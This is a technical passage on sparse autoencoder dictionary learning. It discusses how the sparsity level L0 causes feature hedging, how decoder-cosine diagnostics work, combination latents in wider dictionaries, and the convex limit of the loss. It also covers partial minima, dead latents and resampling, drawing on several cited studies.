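The theorem doesn't predict the last two results. It requires features to occur together but not to be correlated, and it always predicts a positive tilt. The offset b probably explains the mismatch. Once b supplies the average of what the active latents omit, a tilt helps only if the omitted part is correlated with the latent's strength, and the sign of that correlation determines the direction of the tilt. BatchTopK also matters because its threshold can exclude a weak feature regardless of which others are present. A fixed limit on the number of active latents per input excludes features mainly when many others are active, so it could cause some mixing even between independent features.

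A larger experiment used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and about 11 features active per input. An autoencoder with 50 latents recovered the features exactly at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. This mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the true dictionary, because its b stays at zero while training can adjust b to supply the average of the omitted features. By a rough calculation, refitting b would reduce the true dictionary's error by about 0.8, still leaving it well above 2.73. An earlier post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, reports the same ordering for 20 features with about five active. When only four latents could be active, the mixed dictionary had an error of 0.42 and the correct one had an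 error of 0.53.

An autoencoder trained with too low an L0 can keep mixed latents even after the limit is raised. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started some runs at the wrong L0 and gradually moved it to the correct value, 11. Autoencoders that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but those that started at 2 kept many mixed latents.

### Setting L0 too high

At an L0 of 18, the larger toy autoencoder learned many correct latents but also some mixed ones, for a different reason than at low L0. The true dictionary rebuilds these activations perfectly with 11 active latents on average, so no other dictionary can have a lower error. But when more latents may be active, other dictionaries can also rebuild the activations perfectly, and the objective does not favor the true one. The post on L0 reports errors of this kind at limits of 6 and 8, which became worse as the limit rose but showed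 none of the systematic mixing seen at low L0.

How closely L0 must match the data seems to vary. In Bal's toy network, inputs had only about one active feature on average, but k = 4 was still enough to recover every feature, so some excess was evidently harmless. However, k = 6 was too high.

### Comparing autoencoders by reconstruction

Researchers often compare autoencoder designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and count a design as better if it has lower error than another at the same L0. In the 50-feature experiment, a wrong dictionary scores better than the true one by this standard at every L0 below 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that a training method that found exactly the right features would lose such a comparison. Above 11, the true dictionary has no error, but a wrong dictionary can match it, so reconstruction error can't identify the right one there either.

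The toy result shows that the rule can fail, but it doesn't show how often the rule misranks designs that people use. Larger experiments suggest that misranking is a practical problem. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features included correlated and nested ones, and an average of 34 were active per input. They trained several designs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time to explain what remains of the activation, had low reconstruction error but recovered the features poorly. The researchers attribute its low error to exploiting the overlaps between feature directions, so hedging is not the only way to improve reconstruction without recovering features.

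Evidence from another group supports the same conclusion for language models. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) replaced the inner products that a BatchTopK encoder uses to score its latents with cosine-based scores. Both versions reconstructed equally well, but when a classifier could use only the single most useful latent for each concept, its average score rose from 0.667 to 0.808 with the change.

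Even when L0 matches the data, good reconstruction doesn't reliably indicate that an autoencoder has recovered the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and gave the autoencoders the correct width and the correct target L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The test was hard by the standard of compressed sensing, because with m = 3,200 features and s = 20 active, s log(m/s) is about 101, slightly more than the number of dimensions. Recovery was still possible, since a TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all the features in one of the two data settings.

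### Detecting a wrong L0

Since reconstruction error can't reveal the right L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look at the decoder. If many latents have mixed in the same feature, their directions should become more alike. The proposed measure is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = (2 / (m(m − 1))) Σ |dᵢ · dⱼ|, summed over pairs with i < j.

For the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to the true L0 when the researchers represented the features in only 40 dimensions, which made their directions overlap. JumpReLU autoencoders gave a similar curve, and their L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty weights.

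A low c_dec doesn't prove that the features are correct. Rotating a set of perpendicular directions by 45 degrees leaves their pairwise cosines unchanged, so the diagonal "red circle" latents have the same c_dec as the true colours and shapes. A correct dictionary could also have a high c_dec if the network stores related features in similar directions.

The true L0 is unknown in language models, so the researchers compared c_dec with performance on more than 100 classification tasks, using a few latents for each. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classification was best just before that rise. c_dec had a clear minimum for Llama, but for layer 5 of Gemma the minimum lay within a wide, nearly flat range of higher L0 values, so the researchers relied on the bend in the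 curve instead.

At layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most public autoencoders listed on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting latents, have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most autoencoders in use are too sparse. The practice has continued. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) chose the autoencoder at each layer whose L0 was closest to 100.

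The evidence that L0 can be too low is stronger than the evidence for any particular value to use instead. Classification performance depends on more than whether each latent represents one feature, and a bend in a curve is harder to locate objectively than a minimum. The tests also covered only a few layers of two small models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values of L0, alongside other tests where labelled data exist. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise c_dec, which worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

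Independent replications of the central result are hard to find. The hedging paper, *Sparse but Wrong* and *SynthSAEBench* share two authors, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists the hedging paper as a preprint without peer review. L0 also may not always matter much. *Less is Enough* (2026) used TopK autoencoders to guide the creation of training data for a language model, and changing k had only a mild effect on final performance. But such an application may tolerate mixed latents, so the result doesn't show that the latents were equally good across values of k.

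### Is there a single true L0?

In synthetic data, the best L0 depends on the width of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on their 50-feature data. The latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features are active on average, although some hedging remained. The estimated best L0 of about 200 for Gemma and Llama therefore applies only to dictionaries of 32,768 latents, and a wider dictionary would probably need a higher L0.

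A single average L0 may also be too low for some latents and too high for others. To look for mixing in Gemma, the researchers projected activations onto the decoder directions. If a latent mixes features, many unrelated inputs should have sizeable positive or negative projections onto it, so the projections should spread widely around zero. The spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a separate group of large positive projections had appeared. The researchers suspect that some latents had improved while others had begun to mix features. JumpReLU might handle this better because it learns a threshold for each latent, and it did perform better than BatchTopK at high L0.

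The appropriate number of active latents also varies between inputs. *SoftSAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder that learns how many latents to activate on each input, and this number rises with the complexity of the text or image. An average L0 can accommodate this variation, but a TopK autoencoder uses the same k for every input. Even if k equals the correct average, it is too low for complex inputs and too high for simple ones.

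Deciding which features count as active is also difficult. In the toy data, a feature is either absent or present at a strength close to 1, so the count is clear. If a language model has many weak features whose strengths shade gradually into zero, the count depends on the threshold we choose. A reader of the post on L0 raised the related case of almost infinitely many features of steadily declining importance. The reply was that hopefully only a few would be active on any one input. The toy experiments assume this, but researchers have not yet established it for language models.

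## Does a wider dictionary settle on a fixed set of features?

Widening a dictionary reduces hedging because more features can have their own latents. But under an L1 penalty, the true dictionary is not optimal when there are more latents than features, even if the features are independent. Researchers therefore can't rely on widening an autoencoder until nothing new appears.

### What a spare latent does

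If a dictionary already has a latent for each of two independent features with perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂, adding a third latent along (v₁ + v₂)/√2 can still lower the sparsity penalty. When both features are present, at strengths a₁ ≥ a₂, the third latent can reconstruct a₂(v₁ + v₂) at strength √2a₂, so the first latent needs only strength a₁ − a₂ and the second can stay off. The reconstruction is still exact, but the summed strengths fall from a₁ + a₂ to about a₁ + 0.41a₂. The third latent can stay off on every other input, so the penalty doesn't rise on any input.

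Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued along these lines that the L1 penalty may make latents represent common combinations of features. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) followed up in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* and reported such latents. This effect requires only that two features sometimes occur together, whereas absorption requires one feature to depend on another. The original latents keep the right directions, but their activations no longer always match the strengths of the features. For example, if both features are present at strength 1, both of their latents are off.

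*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a more general version for activations spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with negative codes allowed. A dictionary of d perpendicular directions can already reconstruct every activation, but adding any other direction in the same space lowers the average loss, provided λ is not too large. This happens because the penalty shrinks each active strength by λ/2. On inputs where all d strengths are positive, the reconstruction error therefore points along the diagonal and has length √d·λ/2. Activating another latent lowers the loss if the error extends more than λ/2 along that latent's direction, and a diagonal latent meets this condition whenever d is at least 2.

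They also show that a dictionary padded with duplicate columns is not a local minimum, because rotating a duplicate by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss.

Both arguments assume the best possible codes. A one-layer encoder can compute the cheaper code if strengths are always 0 or 1, using

z₁ = ReLU(v₁·x − v₂·x), z₂ = ReLU(v₂·x − v₁·x), z₃ = √2 ReLU(v₁·x + v₂·x − 1).

If the strengths a₁ and a₂ vary, the third latent has to equal √2 times the smaller one, and no single ReLU can compute that. A real autoencoder therefore benefits less from combination latents than the theory suggests, though they may still help.

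A spare latent could also go to a feature that the dictionary lacks. With λ = 0.1 and all strengths equal to 1, a latent for a missing perpendicular feature lowers the loss by 0.90 each time the feature occurs. A latent for a pair lowers it by only 0.056 each time the pair occurs, so the pair is the better use of the latent only if it occurs about 16 times as often as the missing feature. Common pairs can easily occur that much more often than rare features, so a widening dictionary should acquire new features and combinations at the same time.

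### The limit of one latent per activation

In the calculation for nested features, the loss on an activation was lowest when a single latent pointed straight at it. A dictionary with a separate latent for each activation, pointing from the offset b towards that activation, reaches this minimum on every input. With b set to its best value, no dictionary of any width has a lower loss.

In *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008) proved the corresponding result for signed codes without an offset. With an L1 penalty and unlimited width, a dictionary they call trivial is optimal. It copies the data points, and each entry is active on its own point at a reduced strength.

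Far fewer latents are often enough. Dorrell shows that activations on the same ray from b can share a latent, and that activations within λ/2 of b need none. (Dorrell writes the penalty weight as 2λ, so the distance in that paper is λ.) The narrowest optimal dictionary has one latent for each ray from b that contains any of the remaining activations. As λ goes to zero, the best b approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm.

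If b is at zero and every nonzero activation contains a single feature, the rays are the true features, and extra latents do no harm. Otherwise the number of rays grows quickly. With 4,096 features in general position, each at strength 0 or 1, there are 8.4 million possible pairs, and each pair has its own ray. If the strengths vary independently, almost every activation with two or more features has its own ray. The base64 latent's split is an early step in the same direction, and nothing in the objective stops the splitting at a natural level of detail.

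Trained autoencoders are far from this limit. According to Dorrell, adding a latent can lower the loss as long as some activation has a reconstruction error longer than λ/2. In the GPT-2 small autoencoder with 24,576 latents that Dorrell tested, λ/2 was about 3% of an activation's typical distance from the mean. The autoencoder left 14% of the variance unexplained, so a typical error was about 37% of that distance, about twelve times the threshold.

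### A convex version of the problem

Dictionary learning is not convex, so descent may end at a poor solution. Bach and colleagues found that the problem becomes convex if the dictionary can grow without limit, and Dorrell adapted their argument to nonnegative codes.

First, Dorrell replaces the fixed column length with a penalty on squared column lengths and squares the L1 penalty on each latent. Lengthening a column while weakening its latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and at the best such scaling the new objective equals the old one. Second, for given codes, the best decoder now has an exact formula, so only the codes remain to be chosen. Third, the objective depends on the codes only through Q, the table of inner products between the codes of every pair of inputs. For N activations Q is an N × N matrix, and the task is to minimise

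tr[(Q̄ + (λ/2)I)⁻¹ X̄ᵀX̄] + the sum of all entries of Q.

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, X̄ contains the activations with their mean subtracted, and Q̄ is Q computed from codes with their mean subtracted. This expression is convex in Q. The matrices that nonnegative codes can produce also form a convex set if the number of latents is unlimited. Limiting the codes to m latents breaks convexity, but N(N + 1)/2 latents are enough to produce any matrix in the set, so the limit has no effect once m reaches that number.

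Guaranteeing that the problem is convex would require 2.1 billion latents for Dorrell's test sample of 65,024 tokens. The largest autoencoder from Gao and colleagues has 16 million latents, which would be enough for fewer than 5,700 activations. A global optimum itself needs at most N latents, one per activation.

Convexity would not make the problem easy either, because deciding whether a matrix belongs to the allowed set is NP-hard, and training changes the weights, not Q. Bach and colleagues warn that the search over codes and dictionary can still have several local minima at very large widths. They also tested a solvable convex approximation, with an added penalty to keep the dictionary small, on removing noise from synthetic data. With two active elements out of ten in 20 dimensions, ordinary dictionary learning reduced the error by 41% relative to a standard spectral method, and the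 convex approximation reduced it by 6%. The convex version did better when many elements were active, but interpretability researchers are interested in the case where few are.

### Dense features and opposite latents

The ray argument fully answers the question for activations that vary along a single line. The line extends in only two directions from b, so two latents are always enough. For small λ, the best b is the median. If a feature is absent on more than half of inputs, its median is zero, and one latent can represent every other value.

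Suppose a feature is present on 70% of inputs, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its median strength across all inputs, counting absence as zero, is 0.29. One latent is active when the feature is stronger than the median, and a second, pointing the opposite way, is active when it is weaker or absent. The average penalty for this pair is 0.29λ, compared with 0.35λ for a single latent that tracks the feature with b at zero. A one-layer encoder can compute the two-latent code exactly. Both latents lie along the true feature, but the first is off when the feature is weakly present, and the second is most active when the feature is absent.

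A distant cluster of high values doesn't need its own latent, because it lies on a ray that already has one. When Dorrell optimised ten latents on such data, only two were ever active. The objective doesn't require this outcome, because the loss would be the same if several latents shared a direction and were active on different inputs. So even here, the objective fixes the latents' directions but not their number.

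Dorrell uses this result to explain dense latents that Sun and colleagues (2025) found in autoencoders for Gemma 2. These latents were active on 10% to 50% of inputs and formed pairs with opposite decoder directions. The ceiling of 50% fits the theory, since each latent in a pair covers one side of the median. However, the calculation assumes an L1 penalty, whereas the pairs appeared in autoencoders with JumpReLU and TopK activations. Sun and colleagues also found that the pairs disappeared when latents could take negative values, which is good evidence that each pair represents one quantity. But any nonnegative code, whatever its penalty, would need two latents for a quantity that varies in both directions.

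### Features with several dimensions

Some features may not be lines. Dalili and Mahdavi show that in layer 8 of Mistral-7B, activations for the months form a ring in calendar order, and that moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. If a feature's values fill a circle evenly, every point lies on its own ray, so no finite dictionary reaches the lowest loss. But the benefit of each additional latent shrinks fast. The table gives the loss for activations of length one with evenly spaced latents.

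| Latents around the circle | Average summed strengths, exact reconstruction | Mean squared error, one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| 12 | 1.02 | 0.023 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

The middle column applies to an L1 penalty, where two neighbouring latents can share an activation and the lowest possible sum is 1. The last column applies to an autoencoder that can use only one active latent for this feature. Two of the four latents in the first row would be enough to rebuild any point exactly, so a TopK autoencoder with two active latents would not reduce its reconstruction error by adding more.

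Dalili and Mahdavi generalise the last column. Suppose a feature fills a patch of a d-dimensional subspace, its activations have length t, and at most k latents may be active for it. If k is less than d, keeping every error below a small ε requires at least

C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

directions, where C depends on d, k and the size of the patch but not on ε. On a full circle with k = 1, nonnegative latents need 32 directions for an error of 10% and 315 for an error of 1%. For d = 16, reducing the error tenfold multiplies the bound by ten if k = 8, and by a thousand if k = 4. Once k reaches d, a basis of d directions is enough, or 2d if the latents can't be negative.

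They tested this on synthetic activations with TopK autoencoders and counted the latents responsible for 90% of the decoder's contribution within each feature's subspace. For 16-dimensional features, lowering the number of active latents from 64 to 32 raised the count from 32 to 647 and worsened reconstruction. For four-dimensional features, the count stayed near eight. The counts of 32 and eight are twice the number of dimensions, as we would expect from pairs of opposite latents.

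How often the bound applies to language models is harder to determine. An autoencoder with 40 active latents could use several for one feature, and nobody knows how many dimensions most features have. The theorem also requires a feature to take a continuous range of directions. If months were twelve fixed points, twelve latents would represent them perfectly with one active at a time. In an existing Mistral-7B autoencoder, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to month names, and the twelve with the largest contributions supplied only 28% of the activation on those tokens. The representation is therefore more spread out than one latent per month, but the count alone doesn't show whether the cause is geometry or imperfect training.

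Features like these also affect where the extra latents in a larger dictionary go. In the last column of the table, a thirteenth latent on the circle would lower the squared error by 0.0033 per occurrence. A latent for a missing one-dimensional feature of strength 1 lowers it by 1, so the thirteenth latent reduces average error more if the missing feature is more than about 300 times rarer than the circle. In subspaces with more dimensions, error falls more slowly as latents are added, and later latents remain more useful. If many common features are like this, most of the extra latents could go to finer coverage of features the dictionary already represents, leaving rare features missing even when it has far more latents than there are features.

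### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

Bricken and colleagues raised the possibility that a large enough dictionary would contain the true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its units breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight L1 autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and compared them by moving latents from one to another.

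Their method, called stitching, adds a latent from a wider autoencoder to a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the narrower autoencoder lacked. If it rises, the latent duplicates something already represented there. The error usually falls when the new latent's cosine similarity to every existing latent is below about 0.7, and rises otherwise. By that criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest autoencoder were new relative to the narrowest, and adding them lowered its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the narrower dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

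The other latents resemble existing ones, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in groups, replacing the narrow autoencoder's versions with the wide one's. This usually lowered L0. Some swaps were ordinary splitting, where several specific latents replaced one. Other latents in the wider dictionary were similar to several latents in the narrower one, which suggests that they combine those latents. The researchers give the example of a "blue square" latent, similar to the "red circle" latents in the toy experiment with colours and shapes.

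The first two rows of figures below come from the narrow end of their range and the last two from the wide end.

| Width | Active latents per input | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

In the theoretical limit, at most one latent would be active on each input. Here L0 hardly changes between 3,072 and 98,304 latents, although the penalty weight is the same throughout. The stitching results suggest that this is because new latents raise L0 about as much as combined latents lower it. The last doubling in width still reduced error by 6%, compared with 18% for the first. The dictionaries therefore show no sign of settling on a fixed set of features, or of collapsing into one latent per activation.

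Differences between training runs don't explain these results. When Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This test is looser than the one-to-one matching that Nelson and colleagues used on Pythia-160M, because several latents can share a counterpart. Leask and colleagues also repeated the stitching with two public Gemma 2 2B autoencoders, which have 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They again found both kinds of latent, although the cosine similarity threshold between them was nearer 0.4.

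### Do wide dictionaries contain compounds?

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent autoencoder. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

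The components were similar to the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of about the same width. Replacing them with the most similar latents from that autoencoder, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Wide dictionaries thus seem to be built partly from the latents of narrow ones.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. This is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of another random direction in 768 dimensions, by a rough estimate. But some of the remaining 45% may be specific to Einstein. A latent for a real Einstein feature would decompose in the same way if it had absorbed "scientist" and "famous person". So would an undistorted latent, if the network stores Einstein in a direction close to those of related concepts. The decomposition therefore shows that the directions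 share structure, but it doesn't rule out a separate representation of Einstein in the network.

### What is left of "true features"

A dictionary with too few latents would lack some features even if a canonical set of features existed, so the features missing from a narrow dictionary are not evidence against one. Compounds in a wide dictionary are evidence that the objective does not find a canonical set. They are only weak evidence about the network, because the objective also rewards compounds on synthetic data with known, independent features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two models and no very large autoencoders.

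We can still define a "true feature" clearly by what the network does. For example, the interventions on "short" showed that Gemma-2-2B reads the first letter from a shared direction. This definition doesn't depend on dictionary width, so finding the same latent at different widths is only indirect evidence that the network uses it.

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task. In their tests, classifiers that used a single latent did not improve steadily with width, and the best width differed between the eight datasets. Wider dictionaries tended to do worse in a test of removing one concept without disturbing others.

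## Can training stop at a solution worse than the best one?

Absorption, hedging and combination latents can lower the loss, and where they do, better training won't remove them. But gradient descent may also stop before it reaches the lowest loss, leaving latents that the lowest-loss solution wouldn't contain. Tang and colleagues argue that such stopping points help explain merged features, dead latents and absorption.

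### Minima, partial minima and saddle points

A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss. At a local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A local minimum is spurious if a lower loss exists elsewhere. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss, but changing both together may. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero, but some small changes lower the loss and others raise it.

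Suppose the data has one feature, which always has strength 1, and the autoencoder has one latent. The encoder multiplies the feature by u and the decoder multiplies the result by v, so the loss is (1 − uv)². At u = v = 0 the loss is 1. Changing only u or only v leaves it at 1, so this point is a partial minimum. Raising both to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.98, while moving them to 0.1 and −0.1 raises it to 1.02, so it is also a saddle point. Gradient descent would not move if it started exactly there, but from small positive values of u and v it would reach a loss of zero.

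### Convex pieces of the loss

Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The function (1 − uv)² is biconvex, meaning that it is convex in u when v is fixed and convex in v when u is fixed. It isn't convex in both together, because the pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give a loss of zero, but the point halfway between them gives 0.32.

Tang and colleagues prove that their approximate autoencoder loss, which counts only inputs with a single active feature, has this form within each region of weights where every feature keeps activating the same latents. When feature j is present at strength 1, the reconstruction is the sum of (eᵢ · gⱼ)dᵢ over the active latents, where eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder and decoder weights of latent i. Within a region, this sum is linear in either set of weights when the other is fixed, so the squared error is convex in each set separately. It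 is not convex in both together, because the encoder weights multiply the decoder weights.

The formula changes whenever a latent switches on or off for some feature, so the possible encoders fall into regions, one for each pattern of which latents are active for which features. Two perpendicular features and two ReLU latents give 16 regions, and the number grows very quickly with more of either. In this theory, the encoder at a partial minimum only has to be the best one in its own region. An encoder in another region may do better with the same decoder.

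For a fixed encoder, finding the best decoder is an ordinary least-squares problem, so Tang and colleagues suggest optimising the encoder and decoder in turn. They note in an online walkthrough of the paper that this procedure can still end at a spurious partial minimum. Gradient descent changes both sets of weights at once, so it can leave a partial minimum if the point is a saddle.

### Two features and one live latent

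Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which occur equally often and never together. The autoencoder has two latents, and on each input the encoder keeps only the larger one, provided it is positive. One latent represents both features. Its encoder row and decoder column are both (0.71, 0.71) when the column is scaled to length one. The other latent is dead, and its row and column are all zeros.

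When feature 1 is active, the live latent has strength 0.71 and outputs (0.5, 0.5), for a squared error of 0.5. Feature 2 gives the same output and error, so the total loss is 1. With a separate latent for each feature, the loss would be 0.

Changing only the encoder or only the decoder would not lower the loss. The live latent's decoder column is already the average of the two features, the best single output for both, and its encoder row already gives the best strength for that column. The dead latent's decoder column doesn't matter while the latent is off, and its encoder row doesn't matter while the column is zero.

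Changing the live latent's row and column together doesn't help either. Its outputs for the two features form a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one, while perfect reconstruction requires the identity matrix, which has rank two. The smallest possible squared distance from a rank-one matrix to the identity is 1, so the live latent is already as good as a single latent can be.

Other latents do equally well. If we turn both this latent's row and its column to (cos θ, sin θ), the error is sin²θ on feature 1 and cos²θ on feature 2, so the loss stays at 1 for every angle from 0 to 90 degrees. At 0 degrees, the latent represents feature 1 correctly and feature 2 has no latent. Merging two features therefore gives the same loss as representing one and missing the other, and the excess loss comes from the unused latent.

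Whether training can bring the dead latent into use depends on the activation function. Suppose the encoder uses ReLU alone, and give the dead latent the row and column (ε, −ε). It is now active on feature 1 and off on feature 2, and the loss is

1 − 2ε² + 2ε⁴,

which is below 1 for any small ε. The stopping point is thus a saddle under ReLU. If the dead latent's column has length one, as in standard training, and points along (1, −1), the gain is even larger, because the loss then falls in proportion to the length of the new row.

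Training can escape the saddle and still fail to recover the features. One latent could have encoder row (0.5, 1) and decoder column (0, 1), while the other activates only on feature 1 and adds (1, −0.5) to the reconstruction. Together they reconstruct both features perfectly, but the second latent's decoder column has a cosine of only 0.89 with feature 1. Ruling out this solution requires a limit on active latents or a sparsity penalty.

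The Top-1 rule keeps only the strongest latent. On feature 1, the small new latent has strength ε and the live latent has strength 0.71, so the new latent is dropped and has no effect. No small change to the weights lowers the loss, so the point is a spurious local minimum. Raising k to 2 would let the encoder keep the new latent too, which would turn the point back into a saddle.

Even under Top-1, training can escape the worse solution by moving along the flat direction. As the live latent turns towards feature 1, its activation on feature 2 falls towards zero. Eventually, a weak latent that responds to feature 2 can activate more strongly than the live one, so Top-1 selects it and the loss falls. The average gradient doesn't push the live latent either way along the flat direction, but random differences between training batches could.

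### How common are partial minima?

A theorem by Tang and colleagues would make such partial minima pervasive. It assumes that activations are sparse, nonnegative sums of feature directions of length one, with at least two features and at least as many latents as features. It covers any pattern in which each feature activates exactly one latent when it occurs alone, and at least two features share a latent. If some encoder can produce the pattern, then by the theorem there is a partial minimum with that pattern and a positive loss. Ten features can share latents in 115,974 ways.

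The proof starts with an encoder that produces the pattern and uses least squares to find the best decoder. The loss must be positive because one decoder column can't point along two different features. The next step, showing that no change to the encoder lowers the loss, contains an error. The least-squares condition guarantees only that changing an encoder row's length doesn't lower the loss, but the proof assumes the same for changing its direction.

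A small change to the two-feature example gives a counterexample. Let feature 1 have twice the weight of feature 2 in the loss. For an encoder row (a, b), the best decoder column has entries in the ratio 2a to b. For a given column, the best row has entries in the same ratio as the column's. Both conditions can hold only if a or b is zero, and then the latent doesn't represent both features. So there is no partial minimum with this pattern. Training would instead turn the live latent towards feature 1, leaving feature 2 for the other latent.

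A weaker version of the claim holds for features whose directions overlap. Suppose the weights are still 2 and 1, but the features have a cosine of 0.5. A shared latent can then sit 15 degrees from feature 1 and 45 degrees from feature 2, with a loss of 0.63. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower this loss. Under ReLU, training can still escape by adding a small new latent. Under Top-1, training is trapped, because the shared latent is the best single-latent fit and cannot turn without raising the loss. Merging by this route is therefore most plausible for related features under a tight limit on active latents.

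Even a correct theorem of this kind would not show how often training ends at a partial minimum. Many partial minima are saddles, and the proof doesn't show which ones are saddles and which would trap training. The theory also leaves out the L1 penalty, the offsets, and inputs with several features. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that gradient methods reach a global minimum. Their online walkthrough describes partial minima as points where descent "can become permanently trapped", which is a stronger claim than the paper's results support.

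### Dead latents and how to revive them

A latent that is inactive on every input adds nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty. Small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so it receives no gradient. In a ReLU autoencoder, it can become active again only if training changes the offset b, which all latents share. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent may also be inactive because other latents always have larger values, and it can become active again if those values fall.

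Dead latents can be part of the best solution, as they were on Dorrell's cross-shaped data, which needed only four latents. In the GPT-2 autoencoder that Dorrell tested, though, the reconstruction errors were large enough that extra latents could in theory lower the loss, so any dead latents there would be wasted capacity.

Bricken and colleagues introduced resampling to make dead latents active again. During training, it gives them new weights that point towards inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly. In the two-feature example, we could reset the dead latent's row and column to (1, 0). Its strength on feature 1 would then be 1, compared with the live latent's 0.71, so it would replace the live latent on that feature and reconstruct it without error. The live latent would then be used only for feature 2, and training could turn it fully towards that feature's direction.

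The effect of the reset depends on the size of the new row. If the row were (0.2, 0), Top-1 would still select the old latent over the reset one, so nothing would change. With ReLU alone, the same row would immediately lower the loss from 1 to 0.84.

Gao and colleagues instead use an auxiliary loss, a second reconstruction term that uses only dead latents, so these receive a gradient without having to compete with live ones. The dead latents are trained to reconstruct the error that the live latents leave. Tang and colleagues write the term with the whole activation as the target. In the two-feature example, the remaining error pulls a dead latent towards the difference between the features, while the whole activation would not push it to differ from the live latent.

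To test resampling on a language model, Tang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using text from the FineWeb-Edu dataset. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 4,096 activations each, or about 123 million activations in total. One run used standard training, and the other began resampling dead latents after 5,000 steps. The resampled run finished with a lower loss, which they interpret as an escape from spurious minima.

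The result shows that standard training had not reached the best solution available at that width, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. Reviving dead latents makes the dictionary effectively wider, which should lower the loss even if no live latent had merged several features. The run was also short, with fewer than 1,000 activations per latent, so standard training may have been slow rather than stuck. Tang and colleagues give no loss values in their discussion and don't mention repeated runs. A more direct test would check whether latents that had served several features became more specific after resampling.

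### Spurious minima in related problems

*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) gives the clearest proof that ReLU networks can get stuck, though on a simpler problem. It studies training a network whose output is the sum of several ReLU units to imitate another such network on random Gaussian inputs. The target network's weight vectors had length one and were perpendicular to one another, and the trained network could reach zero loss by copying them.

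"Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks" proves that spurious local minima exist when the trained network and the network that generates its targets have the same number of units, for every number from 6 to 20. The proof starts from a point where gradient descent has made the gradient almost zero and the loss curves upwards in every direction. Bounds on the higher derivatives then show that a true local minimum lies extremely close by, and its loss is too high for it to be a global minimum. A computer verified these conditions without rounding errors.

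They also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of network sizes. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a spurious minimum.

| Units in the target network | Same number of trained units | One extra trained unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima in networks with two or more extra units and up to 20 trained units. Larger networks might still have them.

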